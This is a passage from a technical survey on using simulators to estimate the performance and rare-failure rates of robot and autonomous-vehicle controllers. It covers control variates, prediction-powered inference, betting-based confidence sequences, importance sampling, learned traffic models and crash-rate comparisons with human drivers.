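They then trained a small network, a *metric correlator function*, to predict the real score from the simulated score and the commanded velocity. Training on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate. The estimate's variance was about 6% lower than with 200 real tests alone. They report that real tests alone would have needed 38% more samples, but this figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. The variances in their results imply that about 213 real tests alone would match the 200 pairs.

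### What it costs to learn from the pairs

The best weight β is unknown in advance, and estimating it from a few pairs adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this error outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation, the method helps only if the correlation ρ exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of pairs. For 20 pairs, the threshold is 0.24. At ρ = 0.3 the method still helps, but the 20 pairs are worth about 21 real tests, instead of the 22 they would be worth if the best β were known.

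Using the same pairs to choose β and to compute the estimate also introduces a small bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. *Cross-fitting* avoids this. The engineer splits the pairs into two halves, uses each half to choose β for the other, and averages the two estimates. With 20 pairs, cross-fitting raises the minimum useful correlation to 0.35, so at ρ = 0.3 the engineer would get a better estimate from the real tests alone.

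An engineer who has tested earlier versions of the controller could take β from those tests. The estimate for the new version stays unbiased even if β is no longer the best weight, and every new pair can be used for the correction.

Training a correlator uses more pairs than choosing a weight. If 10 of 20 pairs go to training, the correlation must rise from 0.3 to about 0.74 for the remaining 10 to give as precise an estimate as the original 20. *Sim2Val*'s condition for a net gain doesn't account for this loss of pairs. A correlator that reached 0.6 would meet the condition, although the estimate would be only as precise as one from 16 real tests.

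The correlator can also learn from data other than the pairs. In *Sim2Val*, a correlator trained entirely on other types of driving scene still improved the correlation. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for a matching simulated run. A network predicts the real score from features of the scenario, such as the camera image and the car's speed, and this prediction replaces G. The network can learn from simulators, other regions or earlier controllers. Its errors cause no bias as long as the tests used to correct it were not also used to train it.

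One driving case had 1,000 evaluations of each of five earlier policies and 200 of the current one. The variance fell by 38.4%, so the 200 evaluations were as informative as about 325. The "real" score in this case came from a closed-loop simulator used in place of road tests. In another case, using US results to help evaluate a policy on recorded drives in Germany reduced the variance by 15 to 20%.

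### Intervals that are valid with few pairs

A smaller variance does not guarantee a valid confidence interval. The intervals in *Sim2Val* rely on a variance estimated from the pairs, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested these intervals on artificial data with a known mean and 100 pairs. As the number of simulated scores grew, the intervals in several settings contained the true mean less often than they should have. In those settings, the intervals were narrower than those from SureSim, the paper's own method.

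SureSim is based on *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The basic estimate is the one in the lane example, with β = 1. Researchers call the average real-minus-simulated difference the *rectifier*. SureSim requires scores between 0 and 1, and its intervals have a proven guarantee for any number of tests.

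A simple version works as follows for 90% confidence:

1. Compute a 99% interval for the average simulated score.
2. Compute a 91% interval for the rectifier, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Add the two lower ends and the two upper ends.

The two intervals' chances of error add up to at most 10%. Running more simulations narrows the interval from the first step, but only more paired tests can narrow the rectifier's interval. The main version of SureSim combines both steps into a single calculation, which generally gives narrower intervals.

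Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm. They wanted to estimate how well a controller trained to put a tomato on a plate would score, on average, across about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and placed it in the simulator as in the real test. To reduce chance variation, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

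With 60 objects in the pairs and 700 more in simulation, the correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.7. The 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. Based on the variances alone, the saving would be more than 40%. The guarantee probably explains part of the gap, because the combined calculation has to allow for a much wider range of values than the original scores. For a second controller, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%.

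Simulation did not help when the second controller was tested from three easier starting positions. Its real score averaged 0.98, which left little variation to predict, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The real-minus-simulated differences had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores. Correcting the simulation was therefore noisier than averaging the real scores, and none of the SureSim variants beat real tests alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in an analysis of deforestation. With a weak prediction model, the method needed 40 labelled points to reach a conclusion that took only 35 without the model.

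In another robot study, *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026), by He-Yang Xu and colleagues, correction with paired simulation brought all the estimates of a grasping controller's success rate close to a large-sample reference of 65%, but probably mostly by luck. The uncorrected estimates, each from 20 real trials, ranged from 55% to 75%. Correction reduced their standard deviation from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but both figures come from only three sets of trials, too few to measure the spread reliably. The published pass and fail counts imply a correlation of about 0.32 between simulated and real results, which should reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%.

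### Stopping at any time

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the engineer fixes the number of real tests in advance. A test team may want to check the result after each drive and stop once it is clear, which calls for a confidence sequence. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, published a construction in June 2026 that uses simulators to narrow such a sequence. It treats each possible value μ₀ of the true mean as a claim to bet against:

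1. Give every candidate μ₀ a starting wealth of 1.
2. Before each real test, use the simulators' predictions to choose a stake λ for each candidate.
3. After the test, which has a score y between 0 and 1, multiply the candidate's wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ₀).
4. For 95% confidence, exclude any candidate whose wealth reaches 20.

If μ₀ is the true mean, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The interval consists of the candidate means whose wealth has not reached 20, and the engineer can check it after every test.

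The stake depends on the simulators' predicted mean s and variance v:

λ = κ(s − μ₀)/(v + (s − μ₀)²).

Here κ is a number up to 1 that makes the bets more cautious, and the method limits λ so that the wealth stays positive. Suppose the simulators predict a 95% pass rate and the engineer wants to exclude a rate of 70%. With κ = 0.5, λ is about 1.14. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 1.34 and each failure multiplies it by 0.20, so 11 passes in a row exclude 70%.

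If the simulators had wrongly predicted 50%, the stake would be negative and every pass would reduce the wealth. The interval would stay wide for longer, but the chance that it excludes the true value would still be at most 5%. To limit this loss, Chen and Weng use several simulators and give more weight to those that best predicted the earlier real scores.

This approach counts only the real scores as evidence. It takes only an overall mean and variance from the simulators, so it needs no paired tests. But it also cannot use a simulator's ability to predict which scenarios will go badly, which is the source of control variates' large gains.

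*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, August 2026) tested the construction on artificial data, a humanoid robot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a four-legged robot. The intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods, but only 10% narrower over the first ten tests and 32% over the first 30. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the paper used generic probability distributions that did not model the robot in place of simulators. These distributions worked much like a Bayesian prior, except that a poor choice could not make the interval invalid. An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026), used similar bets to improve a single estimate but did not produce an interval.

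An engineer who has pairs can also use them with this kind of stopping. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a prediction-powered version of the betting method gives valid confidence sequences. In either case, the engineer can stop testing at any time but cannot change the controller partway through, because the new version may have a different mean.

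### Which tests can serve as pairs

The correction is unbiased only if the paired scenarios and the additional simulated scenarios both come from the distribution of driving the engineer wants to describe. Test teams often prefer difficult cases. Suppose the simulator understates the largest distance by 8 mm on wet roads and 2 mm on dry ones, and 10% of ordinary driving is on wet roads. The right correction is 2.6 mm. If half of the pairs are wet, the average difference is 5 mm, and adding more pairs in the same proportions will not change it. The engineer can instead weight each wet pair by 0.2 and each dry pair by 1.8, but only if they know the true shares of wet and dry driving.

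The SureSim experiments show how hard this condition is to meet. The additional objects came from an online library because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models existed. In the case with a correlation of 0.59, simulated scores averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The corrected estimate was therefore about 0.78, although the real tests averaged 0.825. If the library objects were harder than the real ones, the correction moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

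The further scenarios also have to start from openings that have no real score. If an engineer made all 2,000 simulated runs from the openings of the 20 paired drives, the two simulated averages would nearly cancel, leaving little more than the average of the 20 real tests.

For a fitted environment model, the pairs must be separate from the field logs used to train the model or choose among its saved copies. A model usually fits its own training logs better than new drives. If it is off by 0.5 mm on the training logs and 5 mm on new drives, a correction based on the training logs removes only a tenth of the error.

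Using more real drives to fit the model therefore leaves fewer to correct it. With 25 drives, an engineer could use five for fitting and 20 for correction. Cross-fitting uses every drive for both tasks. The engineer divides the drives into five groups, fits five models that each leave out one group, and corrects each model with the group it left out. This requires training five models and running simulations with each. When Luo and colleagues used this approach with 100 real robot trials, dividing the data into more groups tended to reduce the variance further.

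The pairs also have to use the current controller. Drives with an earlier version can help fit the environment model or choose β, but their real scores measure the old software's performance.

Finally, these methods estimate means. They can estimate the probability of satisfying a requirement, which is the mean of 0-or-1 scores, but not a quantile. Luo and colleagues list tail measures such as quantiles as future work and describe their method as only one part of validation.

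### Twenty pairs without a failure

A simulator that predicts distances well may predict failures much less well. In the earlier lane example, real distances are normally distributed and 2.3% of runs exceed the 50 mm limit. Suppose simulated distances follow the same distribution and have a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones. Then 20 pairs and 2,000 simulated runs estimate the average distance as precisely as 101 real tests would. But the correlation between simulated and real pass/fail verdicts is only about 0.58, so the same data estimate the pass rate only as precisely as about 30 real tests would. The standard error is then 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.3% failure rate.

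The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for the correlation between two pass-or-fail results. Suppose a simulator identifies 80% of the scenarios that fail in reality and gives a false alarm in 1% of those that pass. It is right in about 99% of scenarios at both of these failure rates:

| Real failure rate | Correlation | Value of 20 pairs |
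|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.59 | 31 real tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 21 real tests |

At the lower rate, false alarms outnumber correctly predicted failures by about 12 to 1, so a simulated failure is a poor predictor of a real one.

These equivalents are averages over many possible sets of pairs. At a failure rate of 2.3%, a single set of 20 has a 63% chance of containing no real failures. If the simulator also passes all 20 scenarios, every real-minus-simulated difference is zero. The corrected pass rate then equals the simulated one, and an interval based on the estimated variance reflects only the sampling error from the N simulated runs. The pairs appear to confirm the simulator even if it can never produce the failures that occur in real driving.

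Those 20 pairs support a much weaker conclusion. At 95% confidence, they show only that no more than 14% of all scenarios pass in simulation but fail in reality. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 pairs without such a case, which is as many failure-free real runs as an engineer would need without a simulator.

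## Rare failures of full-size vehicles in traffic

A robot that leaves its lane in 2% of runs fails often enough for an engineer to see it. A road vehicle may go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes, so the logs of a few test drives will almost never contain one. Most crashes also involve other road users, so the environment model has to reproduce how people drive as well as how tyres grip.

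### The distance needed on real roads

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety if driving were the only evidence. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of US drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

The smallest distance assumes that nothing goes wrong. To show with confidence C that the failure rate per mile is at most F, the cars need

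n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a failure. This is the zero-failure bound for simulated runs, with miles in place of runs. For deaths at 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the cars must have about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. To show that the cars' rate λ is lower than the human rate H, the distance is

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

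where the two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

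A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, so a software update partway through would undermine it. It also treats the human rate as exactly known, which Kalra and Paddock note is optimistic because the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers may leave 60% of crashes unreported.

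The assumed improvement of 20% matters even more. If the cars caused 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, an exact version of the same test would need only about 8 million miles. If they caused 80% fewer deaths, it would need about 580 million.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions, so the message instead considers how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. Suppose a car causes either 0.1 or 10 deaths per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles without a death, an engineer who initially put the chance of the higher rate at 10% should lower it to 4%, and one who started at 50% should lower it to 27%. The message accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends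 heavily on the starting confidence.

### Drawing dangerous conditions more often

Simulation can cover the distance faster, but dangerous events are as rare in ordinary simulated driving as in real driving. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the results for that change.

Suppose other cars cut into the lane ahead of the tested car, and one cut-in in 1,000 is very close. The tested car crashes in 10% of the close ones and never in the others, so the crash probability is 1 in 10,000 per cut-in. If an engineer simulates 10,000 cut-ins drawn at random from this mix, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crash.

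Now suppose the engineer makes half of the 10,000 cut-ins close. About 500 of them end in a crash. Close cut-ins are 500 times as common in this simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000, but its standard error is only about 4% of the estimate. Reaching that precision without importance sampling would take over 5 million runs.

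The correction is only as accurate as the figure of one close cut-in in 1,000. If the real share were three in 1,000, the estimate would be a third of the true value. Importance sampling would not fix this, because it reduces sampling error, not model error.

It can also hide failures in the conditions that the engineer considers safe. Suppose the controller has another fault, which causes a crash in one of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins and doubles the true crash probability. The simulation includes only 5,000 ordinary cut-ins, so there is a 61% chance that none of them reveals the fault. If none does, the engineer would report half the true probability, still with a standard error of about 4%.

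*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Learning which conditions to favour

With one known danger, an engineer can choose the new frequencies by hand. With hundreds of variables, the *cross-entropy method* can learn them from the simulations:

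1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current distribution of conditions.
2. Select the most dangerous 10%, or every failure once more than 10% of runs fail.
3. Fit a new distribution to the selected runs, giving each one its importance-sampling weight.
4. Repeat until failures are common, then simulate a final batch and reweight it.

Suppose a single danger score describes the conditions. It normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the car crashes when it exceeds 4, which happens about once in 32,000 runs. With large batches, the method would proceed like this:

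| Round | Mean score in the simulation | Runs that crash | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Final batch | 4.2 | 59% | |

A final batch of 1,000 runs then estimates the crash probability with a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about 7 million runs.

### Early estimates for highway driving

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to traffic whose behavior was learned from data. They simulated a 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with five other cars around the tested one. They trained an ensemble of networks to drive like people, using government recordings of traffic there and a variant of GAIL, the adversarial method that ENVI also uses. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404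 weights in the networks' last layer. Each run drew new weights from this distribution, so the other cars drove a little differently each time. They chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves.

They estimated the probability that the *time to collision*, the time left before impact if the vehicles keep moving as they are, would fall below a threshold. They measured it from the centre of the tested car and stopped each run at contact. Sideswipes therefore gave lower values than front or rear collisions, and the result is not the probability of a crash of any kind. These are the estimates for a controller that steers by laser scanner, in events per million runs with standard errors:

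| Threshold | Ordinary simulation, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Ordinary simulation, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The cross-entropy method helped most with the rarest events and not at all at 0.20 seconds. The comparison also leaves out the runs used to learn where to sample, which by the published settings numbered another 500,000. With 600,000 ordinary runs, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

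The method did better with a camera-based controller, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. The search for this controller took only 20,000 runs, followed by a final batch of 50,000. At the lowest threshold, the standard error was 18 per million, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per million for 70,000 ordinary runs.

However, the cross-entropy estimates for this controller were below the ordinary ones at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, for example, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 per million and the ordinary one was 432 ± 90 per million. This may be chance, since the four comparisons share the same runs, but it would also happen if the new distribution rarely produced some kinds of failure.

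In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a highway assistant from Comma AI that people were using. They ran it in the CARLA simulator among five other cars, in varying weather, for up to ten seconds per run.

To reach rare failures, they used *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks a small probability into larger ones. With thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > γ for the time to collision T,

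P(T < γ) = P(T < L₁) × P(T < L₂ | T < L₁) × …

If one in ten of the runs that reach each of four successive thresholds passes it, the probability of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. At each stage, the splitting algorithm discards the safest runs and replaces them with slightly varied copies of more dangerous ones. This reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold. A second sampler, trained on the failures that splitting had found, reduced it about a hundredfold, even after accounting for the computation used in the search.

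The time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds in about one simulation in 10,000. Each simulation covered ten seconds of driving, or 200 metres at about 20 metres per second, so Norden and colleagues put the failure rate at one in 1,250 miles. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock used a benchmark of one reported crash in about 526,000 miles.

The two rates are not directly comparable. OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles, which at the simulated rate would have included about 8,000 such events. But human drivers supervise it, and most of the cars have a radar that the simulation lacked. The simulated rate also describes ten-second encounters in one highway setting, and people drive most of their miles in other conditions.

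The failures were more useful than the failure rate. Many occurred in direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one case the vision system's output showed high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not allow for it, and the vehicle accelerated into that car. Engineers can fix this fault without knowing how often it would occur. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic model of human behaviour, and that validating such models was an unsolved problem.

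### Adjusting learned traffic to match crash records

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) tried to simulate traffic realistically, including its crashes. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, reproduces a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A neural network predicts the next positions of all the vehicles jointly from their recent ones. Like ENVI's best models, it is trained with both a likelihood loss and a discriminator.

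On its own, this network causes far too many crashes, because its training data contain too few dangerous moments for it to learn how drivers escape them. Yan and colleagues therefore check each prediction for overlapping vehicles. When two overlap, the simulator either lets the crash happen, with a set probability, or uses a second network to move the vehicles apart.

They find the acceptance probability by repeated simulation:

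new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate.

If accepting 10% of predicted crashes produced 3 crashes per 10,000 km and the real rate were 1.21, the next attempt would accept about 4%. The method then sets a separate acceptance probability for each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe.

After about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, against 1.21 in reality. The researchers had tuned the simulator to the real rate, so this agreement shows that the tuning worked but is not independent evidence of realism. The same applies to the mix of crash types, which they took from police reports for 2016 to 2020.

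The better tests of the simulation are the quantities that Yan and colleagues did not adjust it to match. The simulated distribution of crash severity was close to the one in police reports. The distributions of how close vehicles came in near misses, and of the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it, were also close to the real ones. Speeds and yielding behaviour matched well too, and much better than in SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules.

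The police records determine only how often crashes happen. The movements leading up to each crash come from a network trained on hardly any crashes, and the checks on severity and near misses test those movements only indirectly. Yan and colleagues also note that people may drive differently around an autonomous car. A simulator could therefore reproduce crashes between human drivers at the right rate and still be wrong about crashes with the car under test.

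The roundabout was also an unusually good place to calibrate a model. It had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, about 100 times the national average per mile. An ordinary stretch of road has too few crashes to tune a simulator this way.

### Events that the logs do not contain

If five test drives pass without a near miss, an engineer can conclude from the zero-failure bound only that near misses happen in at most 45% of drives. A stronger claim requires information from outside those drives.

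The most common addition is an assumption about the shape of a distribution. Suppose an engineer has recorded 1,000 occasions when the car ahead slowed down, and in ten of them it braked harder than 3 m/s². The engineer wants to know how often it would brake harder than 9 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. The table compares a normal distribution centred on zero with a power law in which doubling the braking level divides the frequency by 16. Both match the recorded frequency of braking harder than 3 m/s².

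| Braking harder than | Normal distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 4.5 m/s² | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 510 |
| 9 m/s² | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 8,100 |

In 1,000 recordings, the engineer can expect about two stops above 4.5 m/s² under the power law and usually none under the normal distribution. This small difference is weak evidence for choosing between the two distributions, which give answers that differ by a factor of about 80 million.

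The choice of distribution affects simulated crash rates. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares a normal distribution with a shifted power law as models of the random variation in driving. In large closed-loop simulations, the normal distribution produced significantly too few crashes for both human drivers and autonomous vehicles, while the shifted power law produced rates that did not differ significantly from the baseline. ENVI's normal distribution suited the robot's logs, but it would be a risky choice for modelling the behaviour of other drivers.

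Larger datasets help because they contain more rare events. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) built its highway traffic from everyday driving recorded by two University of Michigan programmes. But even large datasets contain few crashes, so researchers add crash statistics and theories about what causes crashes.

Liu and colleagues start from studies that attribute 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. In their simulator, each vehicle has a small chance at every step of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers then raise or lower the probability of each type of error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types matches real records.

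The frequencies here come from the records, but experts decided how the driver errors happen. A driver who overlooks a neighbouring vehicle takes a different path from one who sees it and misjudges its speed. If a tested car copes well with one kind of error and badly with the other, its simulated crash rate depends on which kind the experts assumed.

To save time, the simulator uses importance sampling on one vehicle at a time. For each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total makes its dangerous manoeuvres more often than a real driver would, and the simulator corrects the final estimate for this.

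Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this simulator to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The 2025 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports about 3,500 simulated episodes and 936 hours of running time.

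The simulated traffic does not have to be very accurate to support this conclusion. Even if it made driving ten times too dangerous, Autoware.Universe would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. Showing that a system crashes 20% less often than people would require a simulator with an error well below 20%.

Some researchers generate more simulated crashes without trying to estimate a crash rate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes nuCrash, a set of generated scenarios with far more collisions than nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary driving. Its mix of crash types is close to that in real crash statistics. Engineers can use such a set to compare driving systems in dangerous situations, but a 10% failure rate on these scenarios does not mean that a system would fail in 10% of drives.

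### Do chosen scenarios say anything about risk?

Most companies prefer *scenario-based testing*, in which engineers pick difficult situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop and gives no estimate of the remaining risk. A car that passes every planned scenario still has an unknown crash rate, because the plan does not reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road.

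They propose estimating the probability of failure in a randomly chosen real scenario. If scenario type i makes up a share wᵢ of driving and the car fails in a fraction θᵢ of cases of that type, this probability is

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ.

If a car fails in 2% of cut-ins, and cut-ins are 1% of all scenarios, they add 0.02 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Tests can estimate θᵢ, the failure rate in each type of scenario, but the weights, which are how often each type occurs, must come from data on ordinary driving.

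Zhao and colleagues also question whether chosen scenarios always find faults better than random ones. Suppose a car has a single fault, which makes it fail in 1% of cases of one scenario type. An engineer has 1,000 tests and can either divide them equally among ten scenario types or draw them at random from ordinary driving. The table applies their formulas to these invented figures.

| Share of driving made up by the faulty type | Chance of missing the fault, equal division | Chance of missing the fault, random driving |
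|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.7% |

Equal division is better at finding a fault in a rare type, but random driving is better at finding one in a common type, where a fault does far more harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults this rare would hardly make a car safer.

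A proposed check for simulated tests, called *risk estimation fidelity*, passes a simulator if its estimated failure probability is within ε of the real-world estimate with confidence 1 − α. In one example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) end in a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With ε set at two percentage points, the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails the 95% standard. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%.

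Almost all of that rise occurred because the second batch happened to have a higher near-miss rate, 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence to only 84%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road tests.

Next in the example, the engineers improve the simulator, and its near-miss rate of 2.9% just passes. They then run 50,000 simulations and get an interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for p_sim. But the 500 road tests alone give a much wider interval for p_real, from about 2% to 5.4%. An engineer who kept adjusting the simulator until it passed would also be fitting it to the chance results of those 500 tests.

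Zhao and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. They conclude that engineers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development, combined with the test results in a Bayesian argument.

Parts of this critique have good answers. An engineer who wants to find and fix faults does not need the weights wᵢ, and Zhao and colleagues agree that scenario-based testing suits that purpose. Importance sampling can also turn a focused set of tests into a failure rate if the engineer knows how often each condition occurs. It remains difficult to estimate those frequencies across everything the car is supposed to handle, and to keep the estimates current as roads and traffic change.

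Liu and colleagues use another method to attach a confidence level to scenario tests. They assume that a car that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass similar versions, but that in harder cases this holds for a narrower range of versions. They therefore test most densely where the scenario is most dangerous. If the car passes every test, they use a formula to convert the coverage into a confidence level. Autoware.Universe demonstrated 6 of 14 competencies in this way.

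That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases, which a neural-network controller may violate because a small change in lighting or position can change what it does. The method also skips cases that it classes as trivial, where the car has to do little or nothing, although there is evidence that most autonomous-vehicle crashes happen in unremarkable conditions. The separate estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic partly makes up for this, because most of the driving there is ordinary.

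### What driving companies publish

Waymo was running robotaxis in ten US cities by early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. Its published safety case covers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, behaviour and operation in service. Cruise and Aurora have also described their safety processes. Liu and colleagues consider all these disclosures limited and say the details of the test protocols are largely inaccessible. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight a company gives to simulations built from logs, or how it checks them against real drives.

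In 2023 Yan and colleagues wrote that the leading driving simulators, including those of Waymo, Tesla and Cruise, concentrated on the vehicle, and that the surrounding road users replayed recordings or followed simplified rules. Simulated traffic learned from data has advanced since then, but the published safety processes also give outsiders little basis for judging how far companies rely on it.

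Companies with large fleets can now offer evidence from real crashes. Waymo publishes its crash counts beside the number expected from human drivers. Some of the figures for crashes with a reported injury are:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 |
| Front-to-rear | 102 | 57 |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 |

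How autonomous vehicles' crash records compare with those of human drivers depends on the benchmark. US developers have had to report certain crashes since July 2021, under criteria that differ from those for police reports, as Kusano and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*. Comparing raw totals from the two kinds of report would therefore be misleading.

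The differences in the table are too large to be chance, which supports the point that it takes relatively few miles to demonstrate a big reduction in injuries. The results for rarer outcomes are still unclear. Waymo had 6 head-on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, against an expected 7, and these counts are far too small to show a difference in either direction.

Crash counts are also available only after the cars are on the road, so a company deciding whether to release a new version must still rely on evidence gathered beforehand, including simulation. It can use its older logs and crash records to help build and check the simulated traffic.
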